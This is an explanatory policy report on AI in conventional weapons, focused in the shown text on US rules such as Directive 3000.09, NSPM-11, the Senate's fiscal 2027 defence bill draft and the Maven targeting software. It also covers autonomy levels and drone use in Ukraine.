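# How France, the UK and the US are integrating AI into conventional weapons

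## What does it mean to put AI into a conventional weapon?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in a conventional weapon is software that takes over part of the work of an attack: detecting an object in a video feed, identifying it, tracking it and steering a munition into it. Conventional weapons are non-nuclear weapons, such as guns, bombs, missiles and armed drones. This report does not cover nuclear command, the chain through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the software runs on computers in headquarters, where it helps staff decide what to attack, and the weapon they then use may be an ordinary bomb.

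France, the United Kingdom and the United States are bringing AI into both places. Each has declared how far people must stay involved, but their national definitions differ. The practical requirements of each declaration depend on which part of an attack the software performs.

### One attack, step by step

The targeting cycle is the military term for the whole process of finding a possible target, attacking it and judging the result. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides it into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reduces it to four: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing it. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication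 3-60, Targeting*, staff normally plan strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead, but a target that turns up unexpectedly goes through a compressed version, sometimes within minutes, in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Suppose the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher hidden in woodland. In the find step, a surveillance drone films the area and detection software marks shapes that might be vehicles, so an analyst doesn't have to watch every minute of video. In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the target until they have identified it and located it precisely enough to attack. Classification software can help by comparing the image with known types of vehicle and attaching a label and a confidence score, but it may mislabel a timber lorry as a launcher.

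Then the truck drives off. Tracking software follows it from frame to frame, but if it disappears under the trees, the staff have to fix its position again and may have to find it again first.

The step that the Air Force calls "target" involves most of the judgement and can take the longest. Staff check the launcher against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval. Software can make recommendations at each of these points. It can rank the launcher against other targets, propose an aircraft that is close enough and has enough fuel, or estimate the damage to nearby buildings. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target.

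A commander orders the weapon's operator to engage a target. The operator confirms that the target is hostile and releases the weapon, though in some systems the release is automatic. Guidance software may then steer the weapon to the target. Afterwards, other software can compare images from before and after the strike to help staff assess whether to attack again.

In practice, these steps overlap. An armed drone that detects the launcher with its own camera completes "find" and "fix" almost at once, and its crew may be able to attack without a lengthy approval process. Some decisions also come much earlier. Blanchard and Bruun point out that engineers may decide what counts as a target type while designing the system, months or years before anyone sees the truck.

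### Recommending, guiding and selecting

Public argument about "AI weapons" tends to run together three things that differ in who, or what, picks the target.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself release a weapon. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* treats the Pentagon's Maven Smart System as a leading example. Such a system may recommend a person as a target, but the final decision by definition stays with a human operator, as the legal scholar Wolf explains in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*. A mistake by the system therefore does harm only if someone acts on it. This gives some protection, but less if the operator has little time or no independent way to check the recommendation.

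A weapon with autonomous guidance steers itself to a target that a person has already chosen. The American AMRAAM air-to-air missile is one example. According to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, the missile flies towards its target by inertial guidance, with updates over a data link from the launching aircraft, and switches to its own radar once it is close. The pilot can fire several missiles at several aircraft and turn away while they are still in flight.

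A weapon that selects its own targets is usually called an autonomous weapon system. A person activates it and may limit the area, the duration and the type of target, but does not know which object it will hit. A false identification can lead directly to an attack. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A more recent candidate is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

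The hardware alone often does not determine which description fits. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission under supervision, but in 2023 its chief executive described a procedure in which the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Just Security sensibly concludes that a weapon's category depends on how its owners choose to run it as well as on what it can do. An outsider who knows only the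 technical specification therefore cannot tell whether a government is keeping its promises.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human operator's role. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to Pentagon categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

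These phrases are useful but slightly misleading. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person picked the target, even though nobody may be steering it when it arrives. An operator with two seconds to press a stop button is formally on the loop. The terms identify where a person could say yes or no, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to think. That is why the debate over "meaningful human control" has moved well beyond them.

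### Autonomy without machine learning

None of this requires AI in the modern sense. Some definitions of autonomous weapons include even landmines, as Blanchard and Bruun note, and states discussing the subject at the UN have mostly avoided treating AI as essential to such weapons.

The standard example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed on an aircraft carrier in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, which is nearly the whole compressed targeting cycle. It uses fixed tests to check whether an object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. If the object meets all three conditions, the gun swings round and, depending on its setting, either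 fires or recommends firing.

The Navy automated the Phalanx gun because an incoming missile leaves too little time for a manual response. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the gun's designers wanted it to respond faster than humans can. A 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, which killed 37 sailors, showed the danger of relying on manual operation. The crew normally kept the ship's Phalanx in manual mode. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain told reporters that a lookout saw the missile only seconds before it struck, and that the crew was still switching the gun to automatic when the missile exploded.

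Automatic mode has its own dangers. In the Gulf War of 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on a nearby American frigate locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt. Simple rules can produce bad mistakes, but engineers can read the rules, work out beforehand which objects would satisfy them, and tell crews when to leave the gun switched off.

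Fixed tests work at sea because a missile heading for a ship looks like very little else on radar. A tank in a village is harder to recognise because its image changes with the angle, light, mud and netting, and nobody can write a list of measurements that covers every case. Learned image recognition needs no such list. Developers give a program many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its labels are mostly right, and the program then identifies targets by statistical match. Blanchard and Bruun write that much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns the move to learned recognition, because it could let weapons operate in cluttered, changing surroundings and attack individual people. It can also be cheap to add. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian firms can fit many different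 drones with stand-alone software for target recognition and the final approach.

The drawback is a less predictable kind of error. A learned system tends to fail when conditions differ from those it was built for, and its developers may not know in advance which differences matter. Good results on summer images, for example, are weak evidence that a system will work in snow. An enemy can also try to fool the system or corrupt its data. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the resulting failures can be very hard to foresee or barely perceptible, and that people sometimes notice them only after serious harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also cites poor explainability and bias, and notes that the same recognition software could be used in a weapon or in a decision-support system. In headquarters, one system's mistake can cascade when others build on its output, as the ICRC's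 *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) describes.

Some failures are mundane. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting called it raw and unfinished because it worked poorly on vehicles moving over uneven ground.

### The three rules every attack must meet

The law of armed conflict binds the people who use AI software, whatever the software does. Three of the law's rules often come up in discussions of AI targeting, and NATO includes them in its doctrine.

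Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A crew may bomb an ammunition depot but not a nearby school. If there is doubt whether something normally civilian is contributing to military action, NATO presumes it is not.

Proportionality means that the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A single supply lorry is a lawful target, but destroying it would not justify a bomb that brings down the occupied block of flats beside it.

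Taking precautions means doing what is feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Planners who want to destroy a bridge can strike at night, when it is empty, and call off the attack if a bus drives onto it.

Image recognition helps with only part of this. A classifier may correctly label a tank but miss that its crew is surrendering, which would make those soldiers unlawful targets. It helps even less with proportionality, because the military value of a lorry depends on what the commander is trying to do that day. Precautions are difficult for a more practical reason. NATO requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military, or if they come to expect excessive civilian harm, but they cannot do so once they lose contact with the weapon. This matters a great deal for a drone that searches an area for an hour, though it may matter little for one in the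 last seconds of its dive.

By contrast, the US government argued in a 2018 paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and engagement can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That is plausible for guidance, where missing the aim point may mean hitting the house next door. It is much less obvious for target selection, because greater accuracy does not help if the weapon has picked the wrong object. Before fielding a new weapon, governments may conduct a weapon review to check that their forces can use it lawfully at all.

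### Why jamming and numbers push towards autonomy

The war in Ukraine has given armed forces two strong reasons to accept these risks. One is electronic jamming. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone sees through its camera and steers it by radio, and a jammer blocks that link with radio noise, often just as the drone nears its target. With on-board software, the pilot can lock on to a target from a distance and let the drone fly the rest of the way itself. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (2026) puts the automated stretch at the last several hundred metres. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalled a strike 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, that would have been impossible without the software.

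Jamming also blocks or falsifies satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry as saying that drones navigate without it by matching the roads, rivers and shape of the land seen by their cameras against stored satellite images. Russia is taking a similar approach. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, cites a Ukrainian specialist who says that new Russian strike drones carry on-board target recognition and terminal guidance, and that Russia already uses them extensively.

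Most of this is guidance, and a person still chooses the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described current autonomy as being at the level of single tasks, such as tracking and homing. But if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, guidance software has nothing to lock on to, and the drone is useless unless it can select a target by itself.

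The other reason is the number of attacking drones. Russia attacks Ukraine with Shahed-type long-range drones, and if every interceptor needs a trained pilot, the defender may not have enough pilots or time to stop them all. Ukraine began deploying human-piloted interceptor drones in August 2025. Varenikova (2026) reports that since that November, Ukrainian interceptors have made dozens of strikes on Shahed-type drones with the help of AI, which is meant to shorten detection and tracking. With more autonomy, interceptors could launch automatically as soon as radar detects an attack, which would extend the Phalanx arrangement to a whole country.

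The same reasoning applies to attack. Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones under the command of one operator, and the more drones that operator has, the less attention each target gets. Reduced attention is easier to accept in air defence, where the usual targets are unmanned and an error is less likely to kill someone than an error against vehicles or soldiers on the ground. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned of a wider change, saying that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

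## What do US rules require before an autonomous weapon is built or used?

The US military faces the same pressures and has responded with an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, rather than a law. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds every part of the department and covers weapons from design and testing to use in combat. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update, which is not yet public.

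The directive requires designers to leave room for human judgment, and it requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before the armed services develop and field them. It does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although news reports sometimes describe it that way. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack, although Pentagon officials have blurred this point. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

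### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how advanced the technology is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed to let an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun fits that description when it is in automatic mode with a sailor watching. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

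Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. If an operator fires a missile at a rocket launcher that a surveillance drone has just filmed in a wood, the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. If the operator instead sends an armed drone to search the wood for an hour and attack any launcher of that model, the drone is autonomous, even though a person chose the wood, the hour and the model.

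The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, control when the weapon fires and guide it to the target. Missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. A missile can therefore qualify despite some risk that it will find something else.

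The definitions overlap because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its owners intend it to do. A drone whose software can pick targets but whose crew always does so could arguably meet both definitions. The directive partly resolves this by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous for review purposes.

The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, or any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion appears to cover much of the decision-support software in headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating such software as a weapon system in its own right.

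### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive never defines "appropriate", but a 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The research service adds that human judgment means wider involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who confirms that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, and then launches a missile that chooses among them, could satisfy the standard.

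There is a good case for flexibility, because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town need different kinds of supervision, and a single fixed rule would probably suit neither. But a standard this loose is hard to breach, since officials can call almost any arrangement appropriate for its setting.

More specific requirements give the phrase some substance. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.

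Developers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It states that the goal is not the lowest possible risk, because a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Operators cannot do this to a drone that has lost its radio link, so its safety depends on the limits they and its designers set before launch.

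Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, any treaties that apply, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must train operators in what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it, and certify that operators have had this training.

Combatant commanders, who run US operations around the world, must use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing and approval. For example, if senior officials approved a drone to attack warships in open water, a commander could not simply load a new target list and send it to attack lorries in a town.

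### Two rounds of approval

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons go through testing and legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before "formal development" and another before fielding. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, rather than using it in tests, exercises or experiments.

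Horowitz explained in 2023 that early research is exempt, so engineers can build and test an autonomous prototype without senior approval. But using a prototype in real operations counts as fielding, so it requires the second round of approval.

The service that wants the weapon sends a request to the Pentagon's policy office. A working group of specialists in policy, acquisition, research, law, AI, testing and military planning supports the review. The group can also tell a service earlier whether a weapon needs the review. Three senior officials must then approve the weapon in each round of review.

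| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, the doctrine and the training allow it |
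| Control of the attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or gets operator input; its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
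| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

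The first round mostly examines designs and plans, and the second asks for evidence. The directive sets no numerical standards for either round, such as a maximum error rate, a minimum number of trials or a limit on how large an area a weapon may search. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The officials conducting each review decide whether the evidence is sufficient, so how strict the review is depends on who holds those posts.

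An approved weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. This could matter a great deal for learned image recognition, because developers may retrain it often as the enemy changes its camouflage or vehicles. Not every retraining would be substantial enough to require new approval, but the Congressional Research Service notes that changes to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require new testing.

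### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
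- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as electronic jamming.

The search drone in the wood fits none of these, so it would need both approvals. So would any autonomous weapon meant to select people as its targets, because the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target materiel. This is one of the directive's firmer limits, but it is narrower than it sounds because, as Breaking Defense notes, enemy tanks usually have people inside.

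Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles depended heavily on the word "defending". A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could be attacked at any moment, so its owners could describe an autonomous gun mounted on it as defensive. An operator would still have to be able to stop the gun.

Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard and undergo testing and legal review. Pentagon acquisition guidance must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, which they should do before development and again before fielding.

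The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The directive doesn't define urgency or specify when a waiver expires. A waiver removes both rounds of approval by senior officials outside the service that wants the weapon. The rest of the directive still applies, including the separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality.

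According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires an annual report to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither measure requires the Pentagon to publish the information.

Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Horowitz later confirmed, in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, that no part of the department had triggered the complete process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 revision.

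Breaking Defense wrote that the 2019 answer could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. The policy had existed for more than six years without a completed review, so its early record offers no evidence that the process catches bad designs.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon amended the original directive in 2017, but only to correct titles and references, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, created the working group and added a flow chart that shows officials which weapons need senior review. It also added the Pentagon's AI principles and updated the list of responsible offices.

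Much of the revision made the existing process easier to use. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive had required a review without explaining how to start one. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said they came when they did because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

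The changes to the exemptions may matter more. The 2012 version already exempted supervised defences such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system when they protected people against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and "networked defence", in which the weapon can be away from the base it protects.

Breaking Defense concluded that the supervisor could now be far from the weapon too, and that the weapon could still fire if the network between them failed. This could save lives if an enemy jammed the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fired by mistake, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. The exemption still requires a weapon designed for supervision, though that design is of little use while the network is down.

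The 2023 version added few new limits and made the route to approval easier to follow, and supporters and critics agreed on this overall effect. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said, "It's not a policy of self-restraint." Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, thought the clearer procedure was meant to signal to commanders and project managers that they could go ahead.

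### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Section 3(a) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. It also requires a review of the directive every year to keep pace with AI. The department's own rules had required one only every ten years.

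The memorandum gives little indication of what the new version should contain. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, in line with the administration's wider AI policy. That policy directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also holds commanders accountable for meeting their obligations.

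The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A person could meet that test by watching a weapon and stepping in when something goes wrong, without approving any attack beforehand. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so Hegseth could keep, strengthen or weaken the existing standard.

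Most of the attention went to the memorandum's terms for AI suppliers, as Horowitz predicted in Freedberg (2026), *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate essays on the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz, by then out of government, writes that an update to the directive was already expected and makes sense because the technology is changing so fast, but that everything depends on the update's substance.

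Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more worried about the speed of the revision. He wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies while rewriting the policy on a "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no updated directive was public by early December. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set dates for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, but none of the milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) concerns the directive.

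Hegseth may have issued a new version without publishing it, since NSPM-11 orders an update but doesn't mention publication. If so, the fiscal 2024 defence act would require him to notify the defence committees of the change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. Everyone else can still check the Pentagon's conduct only against the January 2023 text.

### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

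The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting parts of the policy into law, which would mean that only Congress could change them. The proposal is in the committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed the memorandum.

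The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft makes these phrases more specific by requiring that human operators be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in or terminate their operation. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control and would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data.

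These provisions could change what the Pentagon is allowed to build. The directive does not require that operators be able to override an autonomous weapon after launch, although a weapon without that feature is more likely to need senior review. The Senate text, read literally, would require some means of intervention in every weapon it covers. A drone designed to find and attack targets after jamming has cut its radio link would have trouble meeting that requirement, unless a link that works only when it is not jammed were enough to satisfy the law.

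The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection. The directive already calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, but these records would give investigators specific evidence to examine after a bad strike. They could check, for example, whether the software had mistaken a timber lorry for a launcher or had correctly followed a badly chosen instruction.

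A separate incident repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This seems especially useful for AI, because one unit may see a strange error once and dismiss it, while a shared database could reveal a pattern.

The committee would write the existing senior review into law and add criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with far fewer people to do the added work.

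The committee's draft still largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association. The published account of the provisions includes no requirement that a person approve each attack. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which again leaves open what counts as appropriate.

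The provisions have support from both parties on the committee. Most of the language comes from a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. Other parts come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to concern that autonomous weapons could kill civilians without any clear human decision-maker.

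Proposals differ on whether Congress should act before or after the Pentagon updates its policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, recommends in the essay published alongside Horowitz's that Congress put the revised rules into law once the Pentagon has issued them. The Senate committee instead based its approach on the 2023 process. This would protect the existing review if the update weakened it, but might also write into law some procedures that the Pentagon has good reason to change.

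The framework of supervision, records and incident reporting comes from the Senate committee's version of the defence bill. The House has its own version, and its technology subcommittee's draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, begins instead with the review and certification of research budgets. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the bill can go to the president, so the Senate's provisions could be changed or dropped in negotiation.

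The House voted down the procedural rule for debating its version and confirmed that result on 13 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a 27 July motion to begin considering the Senate version as the last action on it. By early December, there was no public sign that either had become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

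## How is the US fielding AI-enabled weapons?

The Pentagon is expanding its use of AI without waiting for the revised directive. Its targeting software is already in use around the world, but many of its newer drone programmes are still orders, trials or plans. The drones in service tend to be less autonomous than official descriptions suggest.

### The January 2026 strategy

The current push began with a six-page memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, commits to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. It plans to experiment widely with commercial AI models, remove bureaucratic barriers, and invest in American strengths such as computing power and two decades of combat data. The memo was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s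 new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

The memo names seven "pace-setting projects", three of them for combat:

- Swarm Forge brings elite combat units together with technology developers, who compete to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.
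- Ender's Foundry builds faster AI simulations and links them more closely to software development and military operations.

Two more projects concern intelligence. One, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The last two put AI models and agents into the department's everyday work.

None of the three combat projects is a weapon on order. Agent Network comes closest to the decision to attack, but the memo doesn't specify which steps an agent may take without approval. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a related tool that uses AI agents to offer commanders new targeting options. The article also notes continuing concern about how much power such agents have and who governs them. A tool like this is still decision support because a commander chooses among the options, but it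 could produce options much faster than staff can check them.

Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month. The memo gave each project's intended users six months to carry out a first demonstration. Hegseth also told every military department, combatant command and defence agency to pick at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

Hegseth wrote in the memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research means that a system does what its makers and users intend. If he meant that, he was accepting that some systems will behave in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 also accepts some failures, but it tells developers to minimise them.

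The Department of War will judge the projects by how fast they deploy software and how much faster operations move as a result. Future funding for AI systems generally will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. The strategy's public text sets no measure for mistaken identifications or civilian harm, though the strategy also has classified annexes. A manager whose budget depends on speed and use has a reason to release software early, so it is more important that someone else can stop a release.

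The memo may make that harder. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law, so the board could in principle waive some of the directive's testing rules. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, which the memo doesn't mention, so it is unclear how the board's power relates to that procedure.

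Hegseth also wants AI suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. That would keep soldiers from working with outdated software, but would leave little time to test how a new model behaves with military data.

The memo does not repeal the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which the directive still applies to weapons. Its passage on "responsible AI" deals with ideological bias in models and with suppliers' limits on military use. The Defense One headline declaring ethics "out" therefore fairly describes the memo's priorities but overstates its effect on the rules. However, the memo orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, which could weaken the principles later.

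### Maven: from labelling video to handling targets

The Pentagon's most widely used targeting software began as an aid for analysts watching drone video. In 2017 US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Project Maven trained image-recognition software to mark objects such as vehicles and buildings. Analysts still had to interpret the marks, and the software had no part in planning attacks.

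Developers later added satellite images and other intelligence, a shared map, and tools for managing a target from first sighting to strike. The result is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. In the case of the rocket launcher hidden in woodland, it could help at every step:

| Step | What Maven can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Mark a possible launcher in drone or satellite images | Decide whether it deserves attention |
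| Fix | Put the detection on a map beside other intelligence about the same place | Confirm what the object is and where it is |
| Track | Add new sightings as they arrive | Judge whether they show the same vehicle |
| Target | Put the launcher in a queue, rank it and suggest a unit or weapon to attack it | Check the law and the rules of engagement, and approve or reject the attack |
| Engage | Pass the approved target to the unit that will fire | Order the attack and release the weapon |
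| Assess | Collect images taken after the strike | Decide whether to attack again |

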